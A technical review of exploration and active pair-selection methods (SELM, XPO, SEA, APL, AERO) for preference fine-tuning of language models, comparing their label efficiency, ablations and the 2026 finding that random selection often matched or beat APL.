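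Mathematically, SELM's optimism term appears to have a strong regularising effect. At the start of a round, the policy and the reference are identical, so the term's gradient averages to zero, as the affirmative nudge's does on ordinary samples. Once DPO has moved the policy, the term mostly amplifies the movement. Zhang and colleagues show that its gradient weights each response by $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. A response that DPO has made half as likely gets a weight of 2 and becomes less likely still, while one that has become twice as likely gets a weight of only 0.5.

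A weaker KL penalty would also let the policy move further from the reference. Zhang and colleagues do not list $\beta$ among the settings in their baseline's grid search, so iterative DPO with a smaller $\beta$ might have matched SELM. Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would test this.

Some of the evidence for exploration fits this simpler explanation equally well. In one test, SELM's samples had higher implicit rewards than those of iterative DPO. But the average implicit reward of a policy's own samples is exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference. If each model scored its own samples, the test shows that SELM had moved further from the reference, not that it had found better responses. PairRM also gave higher scores to samples from policies trained with a larger $\alpha$, which indicates better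 responses by PairRM's standard, but a good regulariser could have the same effect.

Li and colleagues looked for exploration more directly. As intended, policies trained with GEB produced more responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. But the variety of the text barely changed: 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct for iterative DPO, and between 84.2% and 84.5% for the GEB variants. The $-\pi$ variant, which gained most on AlpacaEval, was closest to DPO in variety. Results were also stable when the size of the bonus ranged from a hundredth to a millionth of the main loss. If exploration caused the gains, they would probably depend more on the amount of exploration, although the size of a loss term is only a rough guide to its influence on training.

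In the first round, iterative DPO and the methods that add an optimism term train on responses from the same starting policy, so any gap between them must come from the term's effect on training or from chance. Exploration can contribute to the gap only from the second round. The table shows how far each method was ahead of iterative DPO in each round.

| Method and benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
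|---|---|---|---|
| SELM, Zephyr, AlpacaEval | −0.01 | −0.28 | +2.06 |
| SELM, Llama-3, AlpacaEval | +0.20 | −0.38 | +1.50 |
| XPO, AlpacaEval | −1.13 | +0.97 | +2.02 |
| XPO, Arena-Hard | −0.5 | +3.1 | +2.3 |

The optimism term gave no visible benefit in the first round, which is evidence against an immediate regularising effect. Exploration would explain the later leads, but so would regularisation that mattered only after several rounds, for example by preventing the stagnation that iterative DPO showed in the third round of SELM's experiments.

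XPO's final round comes closest to isolating the effect of exploration, because $\alpha$ was zero and both methods trained with plain DPO. The methods differed only in the policies that entered the round, and therefore in the responses those policies generated. During that round, XPO's lead grew by 1.1 points on AlpacaEval and shrank by 0.8 on Arena-Hard. Both changes are well within the variation between seeds, so they do not show whether exploration helped.

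A crossed experiment could separate the optimism term's effect on the data collected from its effect as part of the loss. Researchers would start from one checkpoint, train one policy with the term and one without, and collect preference labels on responses from each. They would then train on each set of labels with each loss.

| Source of the labelled responses | Training loss | What a gain over the first row would measure |
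|---|---|---|
| Policy trained without the term | DPO | (baseline) |
| Policy trained with the term | DPO | Exploration |
| Policy trained without the term | DPO plus the term | Regularisation |
| Policy trained with the term | DPO plus the term | Both |

The policy trained on these labels should start from the shared checkpoint in all four cases. Tang and colleagues found that a policy learns little from pairs of responses unlike those it would currently write, so a policy already close to one of the two sources would have an unfair advantage with that source's labels. Each row would also need several seeds because of the variation Xie and colleagues describe. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report such an experiment. If the gain appeared only in the third row, developers could get it from pairs they had already labelled, and the optimism term would not be a method of exploration.

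## Thompson sampling, XPO and APL in one codebase

The SELM and XPO papers compare their optimism terms only with versions of iterative DPO, so they cannot show whether an optimism term works better than a selection rule based on an ensemble. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of method in one system. They tested XPO, Active Preference Learning (APL), which uses DPO's implicit rewards to select pairs, and Sample-Efficient Alignment (SEA), their own method based on Thompson sampling. All three had the same starting models, labeller and optimiser as a passive online baseline. SEA performed best, and Liu and colleagues reported that it was two to five times as label-efficient as passive collection. Part of that gain comes from training on pairs that SEA's own reward model labels.

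### How SEA works

Thompson sampling acts on one plausible reward function drawn at random. Exact Thompson sampling is impossible for a language model because nobody can compute exactly how plausible each reward function is or search every possible text for the best one, and a reward function cannot generate text by itself. SEA approximates it with an ensemble, a search over sampled candidates, and a policy trained on two sources of labels.

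The ensemble consists of 20 small networks on top of PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter model that ranked responses in the SELM experiments. PairRM's weights stay fixed, and a penalty pulls each network towards its random starting weights, as in the Gemini Nano study. Picking one of the 20 networks at random stands in for drawing a plausible reward function.

SEA avoids searching all possible texts by choosing from 20 responses that the current policy writes to each prompt. A network chosen at random from the ensemble picks the first response of the pair. The second is the candidate whose comparison with the first varies most across the ensemble. As the policy improves, more of the 20 responses are good, so the search gets closer to finding the best possible response.

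The policy then trains on a mixture of real labels and the ensemble's own:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}[\ell_\theta] + (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\mathcal{B}}}[\ell_\theta]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the loss on one pair, such as the DPO loss, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of pairs with real labels, and $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}$ is the set that the ensemble labelled. The share of real labels, $\gamma$, is 1 for the first 1,000 samples and 0.7 after that. For each pair in $\tilde{\mathcal{B}}$, one randomly chosen network labels the winner. The ensemble trains only on real labels.

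Liu and colleagues use the mixture because it supplies training pairs that annotators don't have to label, and because it makes the policy more likely to generate responses that individual networks score highly. A policy trained only on real labels might never generate the response that a particular network would score highest, in which case the search could not find it.

For the same number of real labels, SEA's policy has trained on about 1.4 times as many pairs as the passive policy. If the ensemble's labels were as good as real ones, that difference alone would make SEA about 1.4 times as label-efficient.

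### The four methods on one task

The task was to write short summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The starting policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on the task. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, supplied the preference labels and also determined the win rates. The labels always favor the response it scores higher, so they contain no random noise.

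Each run had 50,000 prompts and a budget of 50,000 labels, and each method ran with three random seeds. The policy learned from batches of 128 pairs, so the passive arm went through about 390 cycles of generating, labelling and training, compared with three cycles in the SELM and XPO experiments. Liu and colleagues argue that a few large rounds are a poor test of methods whose theory assumes many small ones.

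They also ran the offline, passive and SEA arms with IPO and SLiC, two other losses for training directly on preference pairs. They ran APL and XPO only with DPO, which both methods depend on.

In all nine combinations of model size and loss, passive online training beat offline training, and SEA beat both. With the 1-billion-parameter model, offline training ended at a win rate of about 70% against the starting policy, whichever loss it used. SEA improved most with DPO.

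The rival exploration methods, XPO and APL, lost their advantage over passive collection as the models grew. XPO finished slightly ahead of passive collection at 1 billion parameters but behind it at the larger sizes. APL learned much faster than passive collection at 1 billion parameters but performed almost the same at 6.9 billion.

Liu and colleagues ran the methods in one codebase but did not tune them equally. They used the settings recommended in the original papers for APL and XPO, but chose the strength of SEA's ensemble penalty by a coarse search. XPO's published schedule for its optimism term covers three large rounds, and it is not obvious how to adapt it to training with hundreds of small updates. XPO's poor result here is therefore weaker evidence than SEA's lead over the passive baseline.

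The ranking of APL and XPO also depended on the labeller. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model, the learning curves became noisier. APL again learned fast at first, but passive collection overtook it. SEA still did best, and XPO also finished ahead of passive collection.

### How much of the gain is exploration

Liu and colleagues ran ablations of SEA with DPO and the 1-billion-parameter model. Some versions answered test prompts with a single response from the policy, and others used the ensemble to pick the best of several responses.

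| Version | Pairs sent for labelling | Ensemble labels in policy training | Test response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (passive online DPO) | Ordinary samples | No | Single |
| 2 | Selected with the ensemble | No | Single |
| 3 (SEA) | Selected with the ensemble | Yes | Single |
| 4 | Ordinary samples | No | Best of several |
| 5 | Selected with the ensemble | No | Best of several |
| 6 | Selected with the ensemble | Yes | Best of several |
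| 7 (as in the Gemini Nano study) | Selected with the ensemble | Policy never trains | Best of several |

Version 2 beat version 1, and version 3 beat version 2. With best-of-several answers the order was the same, with version 6 first and version 4 last. Selecting pairs therefore helped even without ensemble labels, and adding those labels helped further. Version 7 stopped improving once its reward model converged, because its fixed policy limited the responses it could choose from. This supports the earlier objection that the Gemini Nano result may not carry over to policies that learn.

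Versions 1 and 2 still differ in more than their use of uncertainty. Version 2 chooses from 20 candidates, so its pairs may have a wider score gap, which can help DPO on its own. No version trained on the best and worst of the 20. No version combined ordinary pairs with ensemble labels either, so the ablation does not show how much a passive method would gain from those labels.

Later runs by Singhal and colleagues suggest that using the ensemble's labels can greatly reduce the number needed from the labeller. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their method, AERO, sent a fixed share of prompts to the labeller and left the rest to its ensemble, and they tried several different shares.

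| Share sent to the labeller | Real labels after 500 updates | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10,400 | 66.2% |
| 25% | 16,700 | 65.6% |
| 65% | 39,800 | 66.8% |

The win rates are within about a point of each other, although the last run used nearly four times as many real labels as the first. Changing who labels the pairs, while keeping the same rules for choosing them, can therefore reduce the number of real labels needed by as much as SEA does. But each row is a single run, and the reward model that provided the labels was also the judge. The reduction in labels also isn't entirely separate from exploration, because the ensemble learned from the prompts on which its members disagreed most.

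Singhal and colleagues also compared AERO with SEA on TL;DR, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and one seed. After the same number of updates, AERO did about as well as SEA but sent about 32% of prompts to the labeller, while SEA sent 70%. On this task, the ensemble could apparently have labelled more than half of the pairs that SEA sent to the labeller.

In a check on the Llama model, just 76.4% of the ensemble's 6,381 labels matched the labeller's, even though AERO gives the ensemble only the prompts on which its members mostly agree. SEA has no such filter, so its ensemble labels may be less accurate.

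The two teams also disagree about how the ensemble should label a pair. Liu and colleagues use one randomly chosen network because they worry that averaging would hide the ensemble's uncertainty from the policy. When Singhal and colleagues replaced averaging with this rule in AERO, performance was similar at first but lower for most of the second half of training. Averaging may be safer in AERO because its ensemble labels only prompts where the networks mostly agree, so averaging hides less uncertainty.

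### Serving users and paying annotators

The best selection rule depends on who sees the responses. A company can show paid annotators poor responses if the labels produce a better final model, but when it asks its users to compare two responses, both need to be good because the comparison is part of the service.

The theory of bandits, which studies how to choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, treats these as different problems. For a live service, the aim is to keep the total regret low. The regret of one comparison is the reward of the best response, $y^*$, minus the average reward of the two responses shown:

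$$R = r(x,y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2)\big]$$

When annotators are paid to provide the labels, regret during collection does not matter, and the aim is to reach a good final policy with as few labels as possible.

For the four answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the regret would be 0.17 points for showing A and B and 2.83 for showing C and D if the mean scores were the true rewards. A user asked to choose between C and D gets an error or an irrelevant answer either way, whereas a paid annotator loses nothing.

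Double Thompson sampling suits live use because each response it picks is ranked first by some plausible reward function. It can be slow for paid annotation because it may keep comparing responses that the ensemble confidently rates as good and neglect others that might be better. SEA therefore picks only the first response this way.

Liu and colleagues compared both rules with one that picks the most uncertain pair regardless of quality. They measured the average win rate of the responses sent for labelling, which matters to users, and the trained policy's win rate on held-out prompts.

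| Selection rule | Place by responses shown during collection | Place by trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | 1st | 3rd |
| Thompson sampling, then highest variance | 2nd | 1st |
| Most uncertain pair | 3rd | 2nd |

Double Thompson sampling gave users the best responses but improved the final policy most slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that its response pairs are less informative, and that they also produce smaller training gradients because both responses are of similarly high quality. Melikidze and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for double Thompson sampling's poor result with DPO.

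The uncertainty rule ranked above double Thompson sampling here, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues found the opposite with a fixed Gemini Nano. This fits the earlier suggestion that pure uncertainty works better when the policy learns, but the task and models also differed, so the reversal could have other causes.

The uncertainty rule also differed slightly from infomax, because it measured how much the networks disagreed about the difference in reward between two responses, rather than about the probability that one wins. In the blue-sky example it would also choose C and D first, but its second choice would be A and C. The three models score A above C by 4, 1 and 4 points, so they agree on the winner and disagree only about the margin. Labels on such pairs can add little, which may be one reason this rule did worse than SEA's.

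### SEA on newer models

Liu and colleagues presented the original comparison at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. It covered a single summarisation task and used Pythia models from 2023. Singhal and colleagues have since rerun SEA and passive online DPO on newer models, with general instructions instead of Reddit posts. They used the settings that Liu and colleagues recommend and the same labelling reward model. They were comparing SEA with their own method, so they had no incentive to overstate SEA's performance.

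They also included COPO, whose optimism term favours rarely seen responses, and adapted it to the same labelling budget. The table gives final length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the number of real labels in brackets.

| Model | Passive online DPO | COPO | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.1 (64,000) | 11.5 (45,300) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.9 (64,000) | 12.5 (64,000) | 14.2 (45,300) |
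| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.5 (38,400) | 38.9 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) |

SEA beat passive collection on all three models with about 30% fewer labels. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 40.6 with 9,300 labels, about a quarter of the labels the passive baseline used to reach 40.5. On the smallest model, it also needed 9,300 labels to pass the passive baseline's best checkpoint, which had used 38,400. On Qwen, it needed about 23,000 labels (interpolated between checkpoints) to match the passive baseline's final score, a label-efficiency gain of 2.8.

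All three estimates lie within the original range of two to five, even though AlpacaEval's judge supplied no training labels. The estimates are rough because they depend on single runs and on curves for passive collection that had flattened or fallen.

At the first Qwen checkpoint, after 100 updates, SEA and the passive baseline had trained on the same number of pairs and scored almost the same, 11.45 and 11.46. SEA had used 9,300 real labels and the baseline 12,800. SEA needed fewer real labels only because its ensemble labeled some of the pairs. Its lead in quality appeared later.

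On Arena-Hard, the final 8-billion-parameter SEA model scored 15.8 after correction for style, compared with 17.7 for passive online DPO and 17.0 for the starting model. The confidence intervals overlap, so this does not show that SEA made the model worse, but its gain on AlpacaEval did not appear on this benchmark.

COPO beat passive collection only on the smallest model, much as XPO had in the original comparison. Li and colleagues also found no consistent gain from XPO on Llama-3 and Mistral models, but they did not test SEA.

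No published experiment on newer models appears to have run all four original methods together. The code for such an experiment exists in sail-sg's released package, *oat-llm*, which includes SEA, APL and XPO. The closest later evidence on APL is the 2026 experiment by Oh and colleagues, which tests a rule modelled on it.

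## Active Preference Learning and its 2026 comparison with random selection

Active Preference Learning (APL) computes its selection scores from the policy itself, so it needs no ensemble or separate reward model. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reported in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that it raised win rates by 1 to 6 points on average over random selection. In later tests in the shared codebase of Liu and colleagues, this advantage had disappeared by 6.9 billion parameters. In 2026, Oh and colleagues found negligible gains on newer models, and their detailed results are less favourable to APL than that summary, since random selection usually won when training was stable. This is good evidence against APL's selection rule on current models, but much weaker evidence against exploration in general.

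### Two scores computed from the policy

In each round, the current policy generates two responses to each of a few thousand prompts. APL ranks the pairs and sends the top 128 for labelling. The policy is then reset to its starting weights and trained with DPO on all labels collected so far. Each prompt supplies only one pair, so the ranking mainly decides which prompts get labels. Infomax on Gemma instead chose among 120 pairs for the same prompt.

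One score is the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, estimated from eight samples:

$$\mathcal{H}(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\log \pi_\theta(y^{n} \mid x)$$

Entropy is high for a prompt when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. Muldrew and colleagues expected the policy to misjudge preferences more often on these prompts.

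The other score is the size of the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses:

$$m(x,y_1,y_2) = \big|\,h_\theta(x,y_1) - h_\theta(x,y_2)\,\big|$$

Here $h_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A large margin means that the policy, used as a reward model, gives one response a high probability of being preferred.

Active Preference Learning tested the entropy and margin scores separately and in sequence. On the summarisation task, the combined version drew 8,192 prompts, kept the 2,048 with the highest entropy, and sent the 128 pairs with the largest margins for labelling.

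Entropy also depends on length, because a response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the policy's answers to one prompt are 100 tokens long and average 1 unit of entropy per token, the prompt scores 100. A prompt with 10-token answers that average 3 units per token scores 30, although the policy is less certain about each token.

### Why correct a confident mistake?

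The argument for choosing pairs with large margins is that DPO gives more weight to pairs the implicit rewards got wrong. If the implicit rewards give one response a 98% chance of winning and the labeller prefers the other, the pair gets a weight of 0.98, about twice the 0.5 of an undecided pair. Muldrew and colleagues reason that the implicit rewards are often wrong early in training, so choosing pairs with confident predictions should turn up many mistakes worth correcting.

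But APL must choose a pair before it has the label, and a confident prediction that turns out right gets a weight of only 0.02. Let $p$ be the probability that the implicit rewards give to the favoured response, and $q$ the share of such pairs on which the labeller disagrees. The average weight is then

$$\bar{w} = q\,p + (1-q)(1-p)$$

For an undecided pair, $p$ is 0.5, so the weight is 0.5 whichever response the labeller prefers. When the policy is 98% confident, the average weight is 0.12 if its prediction is wrong 10% of the time, 0.40 if wrong 40% of the time, and 0.60 if wrong 60% of the time. A confident pair therefore has a higher average weight than an undecided one only if the policy's confident predictions are wrong more than half the time. Tang and colleagues found that implicit rewards did no better than chance on a policy's own samples. If predictions are wrong exactly half the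 time, the average weight is 0.5 at every level of confidence.

The margin rule could still help by not wasting labels on pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO multiplies the weight by the difference between the gradients of the two responses, which is close to zero for these pairs. Their margins are also close to zero, so APL avoids them, as the variance rule on Gemma did.

Muldrew and colleagues checked the pairs after they were labelled. Random selection produced a fairly even spread of predicted probabilities, while the margin rule selected many confident mistakes. The rule also selects confident correct predictions, and whether it gains anything from its heavier weights depends on the balance between the two.

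### The 2024 results

The original experiments trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to complete IMDB film reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the trained policies. The researchers chose it over the cheaper GPT-3.5 after having each model judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

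The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over nine seeds, with 1,024 test prompts per evaluation. The win rates are against the starting model on IMDB and against human-written summaries on TL;DR.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
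| TL;DR | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The random arm also labels fresh samples from the current policy, so on-policy sampling can't explain the margin rule's lead. Standard errors are about a point or less, so the lead is well established on IMDB at 256 labels and fairly well established on TL;DR at 512. The two arms could not really differ at 128 labels, because the policy and the reference were still identical when APL chose the first batch, which made every margin zero.

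These win rates imply modest label savings. On IMDB, the margin rule reached an 82% win rate with 256 labels, while random selection needed an estimated 450 by interpolation, roughly 1.7 times as many. At an 87% win rate, the ratio fell to about 1.4. On TL;DR, random selection's win rate rose by only one percentage point between 256 and 512 labels, too little to estimate a reliable ratio.

Selecting by entropy alone helped little. Adding entropy to the margin rule improved results slightly on IMDB at the larger budgets but not consistently on TL;DR, and it required extra sampling, so Muldrew and colleagues recommended the margin rule alone.

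They also tested a version on IMDB that needed less compute because it took a single gradient step on each new batch instead of retraining from the start. The margin rule again beat random selection across three seeds. The advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend on full retraining, though all these results come from models with fewer than a billion parameters and budgets of fewer than 800 labels.

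### Random selection on newer models

Oh and colleagues used four newer policies: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback and from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. They used six judges. Three were open reward models, which they class as weak (DeBERTa), strong (Skywork) and safety-aligned (Beaver), and the other three were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano.

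Each run lasted 625 steps of 64 pairs. Each sample was used for four updates, so a run used about 10,000 labelled pairs, and both arms had the same label budget. The active arm used an APL-style rule that filtered first by entropy and then by margin. This resembles the combined version that Muldrew and colleagues had tested but not recommended.

The table shows selected results. Win rates are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations. The last two columns give the average change in accuracy on standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

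| Dataset, judge and policy | Random, win rate | APL, win rate | Random, accuracy | APL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.547 ± 0.001 | 0.490 ± 0.009 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.851 ± 0.012 | 0.664 ± 0.010 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.925 ± 0.027 | 0.720 ± 0.019 | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.623 ± 0.013 | 0.643 ± 0.023 | +0.56 | −0.58 |
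| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 0.549 ± 0.199 | 0.759 ± 0.202 | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.737 ± 0.387 | 0.965 ± 0.003 | −11.54 | −0.88 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.807 ± 0.020 | 0.439 ± 0.341 | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.426 ± 0.224 | 0.615 ± 0.070 | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Oh and colleagues report results for 27 combinations of dataset, judge and policy. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and APL in 10, and random selection led by about 2 points on average.

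That average includes eight combinations in which at least one arm lost much of its general ability, and all of APL's wins by more than 2 points came from these eight. In the other 19 combinations, neither arm lost more than 5 points of benchmark accuracy. Random selection won 15 of those and APL won four, with random selection ahead by an average of 6 points across all 19.

The comparison is clearest with judges from the GPT-5 family. With these judges, random selection beat APL in all six combinations by 3 to 19 points, and neither method lost notable accuracy. In most of the combinations, the gap is several times the standard deviation between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain it. APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle of selection and training.

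### Capability collapse

A policy can raise its win rate while becoming useless. Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on preference labels from Beaver and checked 16 responses at each stage.

| Training step | Average length, characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | not given |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not given |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not given |
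| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 0.70 |

By the end of training, the policy gave an empty response to every prompt and still beat its starting version more than 70% of the time. The reward model evidently scored an empty response above many real ones. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response, so once short responses started to win, each round of labels pushed the policy further toward them.

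The policy collapsed differently with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, writing sentences unrelated to the prompt. For example, it answered a question about what naphthalene does with a claim about an election.

These failures varied widely between seeds, which the three-seed averages don't show. For Llama-3.2-3B with DeBERTa on harmlessness, random selection had an average win rate of 0.737 and a standard deviation of 0.387. If two of the three runs scored the same, they would have reached about 0.96 and the third about 0.29. The two better runs would then have matched APL's average of 0.965, and APL's 23-point lead would come from one failed random-selection run rather than from better learning in a typical run.

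The Gemma result with Beaver is harder to interpret. APL led by 21 points and avoided the 9.55-point loss of accuracy seen with random selection, but the seeds varied so much that the standard error of the lead is about 16 points. The accuracy loss had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which again suggests that one of the three random runs failed. If APL made no difference and every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing, all three APL runs would still avoid collapse about 30% of the time.

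Reducing collapses through active selection would still be useful, but it would improve stability rather than label efficiency, because a collapsed policy's win rate no longer measures quality. More labels would not fix a collapsed policy, since Gemma's responses got worse as training went on. A developer could also try to prevent collapse without active selection, by stopping training earlier, penalising distance from the reference model more strongly or using a better judge.

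APL was more stable than random selection on only one dataset. On harmlessness prompts, random selection lost more than 5 points of accuracy in four combinations, while APL did so in none. On UltraFeedback, each method lost that much in three combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL does not prevent collapse or reduce variance significantly better than random selection.

Benchmark accuracy may also miss some failures. The researchers use a length-normalised score, which normally compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options and does not require it to write anything. A policy that has learned to give empty responses could keep part of its score, so APL's steady accuracy with Beaver does not prove that its responses remained usable.

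Weak judges are probably not the only cause of collapse. All three UltraFeedback combinations with Skywork, the judge classed as strong, had large losses under random selection. A lower learning rate may also explain why the runs with GPT-5 judges did not collapse, since they used a fifth of the rate used with the open reward models.

### Is strong pretraining the reason?

Oh and colleagues attribute APL's failure to the strength of modern pretrained models. Such a model already writes varied and mostly sensible responses, so a random pair of its samples usually contains a useful contrast. They call this "cheap diversity" and argue that it leaves little room for a selection rule to improve on random selection.

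If random pairs are already informative, a good selection rule gains little over them, but it shouldn't do 6 points worse on average, as this one did in the stable runs. Something about the rule, or how it interacted with training, seems to have made the labels on its chosen pairs less useful than labels on random pairs.

The experiment also did not include a weakly pretrained policy for comparison. A direct test of the explanation would add an older model such as GPT-2 or Pythia to the same set-up. If the explanation is right, APL should beat random selection on the older model and only match it on the newer ones. Results from other methods also count against the explanation as a general account. AERO and SEA both beat passive collection on Llama-3-8B, and the variance rule beat random selection on Gemma, so strong pretraining may reduce the benefit of selection but evidently does not remove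 it.

A more specific explanation is that APL doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. Entropy is high for any prompt with many acceptable answers, even if the policy already ranks those answers as people would. The margin reflects a single model's confidence and doesn't show whether another label would change that model's predictions. In the blue-sky example, if the mean scores are used as implicit rewards, A and C have the largest margin, and best-and-worst sampling selects the same pair.

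A large implicit margin is also not a reliable sign that a labeller will see a large difference between the responses. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between implicit margins and those of an external reward model, which scored the other response much higher in some pairs with high implicit margins. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the two measures often give contradictory ratings of the same data.

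The strongest evidence against the rule comes from an experiment that reversed it. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) started with a Llama-3-8B policy that had already had one round of DPO. The policy generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and PairRM labelled the pairs with the largest margins, the pairs with the smallest margins, or random pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, the smallest margins produced the best policy, followed by random selection and then the largest margins. The order was the same whether the researchers chose a pair within each prompt or chose among prompts that each had one random pair, and whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the results.

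Yang and colleagues also measured how often the implicit rewards predicted PairRM's preference. The predictions were right on 63% of the largest-margin pairs within prompts and 55% of the smallest. Large-margin pairs receive less weight on average than undecided pairs when confident predictions are right more often than wrong, as they were here. If the implicit rewards gave one response a 90% chance of being preferred and were right 63% of the time, the average weight would be 0.40, compared with 0.5 for an undecided pair.

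The advantage of choosing pairs with small margins grew over three rounds of training. Always choosing the smallest margins kept improving the policy, while random selection improved it for the first round or two and then made it worse. Selecting pairs by margin can therefore help a modern 8-billion-parameter model, at least with PairRM as the labeller, if the rule favours small margins over large ones.

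The 2024 findings need not contradict each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that large margins help in the setting Muldrew and colleagues assume, where the policy is at the very start of preference training and has a tiny set of labels. At that stage, its implicit rewards often rank pairs wrongly by a large margin. As the rewards improve, large margins increasingly identify pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) starts from the same gradient as Muldrew and colleagues but reaches the opposite rule, because it assumes that the policy already favours the winner of each pair. Among such pairs, those with the smallest gaps have the largest weight.

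If this is right, the large label budget in the 2026 test put APL at a disadvantage. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, whereas Oh and colleagues collected about 13 times as many. Many of those labels may have gone to pairs that the policy already ranked correctly by then.

Oh and colleagues also used a different training method, LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This limits how the policy can change, and so perhaps how much it can learn from unusually informative pairs. But both arms used LoRA, and it does not explain why APL fell behind. Three seeds are few for estimating how often runs collapse, but they are enough to show the larger gaps in the stable runs, where results were similar across seeds.

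Oh and colleagues tested only the two-stage rule, without an arm that used the margin rule alone, so we can't tell which stage caused the loss. The entropy stage could have caused it by concentrating labels on prompts with long or open-ended answers. The margin stage also depends on length. When Yang and colleagues divided each implicit reward by the length of its response, the ranking of pairs across prompts changed considerably.

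Researchers have also proposed rules that do more than take the largest margin. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, base their selection on an approximation that treats the DPO objective as linear in the network's last layer. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the classical criteria behind many such methods do not suit preference data, and report better sample efficiency with two new algorithms. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, propose another method for choosing which pairs to label for DPO. The 2026 comparison included none of these methods.

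Oh and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could add arms that select for the smallest margins or the greatest ensemble disagreement. If both arms only matched random selection on all four policies, strong pretraining would become a much better explanation, but if either beat random selection, the problem would be APL's selection rule.

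## Selecting comparisons from recorded labels, including human ones

Like almost all tests of exploration on newly generated responses, the APL experiments used labels from GPT models and reward models. But developers most want to reduce the number of human labels they need. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that 100,000 comparisons would take more than four years of full-time work, at five minutes each. Researchers therefore usually test selection rules on comparisons that people have already judged.

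The results conflict. Gleave and Irving found that no rule for choosing comparisons beat random selection. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, reported that their method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels, and the 33% figure comes from the same kind of data that Gleave and Irving used. Later studies mostly favour active selection, but few combine human labels, an ordinary pool of comparisons and a trained policy.

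### The replay design

A replay experiment has four steps.

1. Researchers take a dataset of comparisons that people have judged, and hide the labels.
2. A selection rule scores the hidden comparisons and picks one, or a batch.
3. The researchers reveal the labels on those comparisons and update the model. The rule then picks again.
4. A control arm repeats the process with random picks, and the researchers test both models on comparisons that neither arm could pick.

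The labels include the raters' mistakes and differences of taste, which a simulator may not reproduce. Extra runs also add no labelling costs. Zhao and Jun could average 50 runs, for example, while Oh and colleagues had three seeds per combination.

Replay can't test a new response, because nobody has labelled it. Each prompt usually has only one or a few stored pairs to select from. Gleave and Irving warn that replay may underestimate active selection because newly generated pairs might be more informative than any in the dataset. The stored responses also come from other models. Tang and colleagues found that training on such pairs improves a policy much less than training on its own samples, so replay is better suited to comparing reward models than policies.

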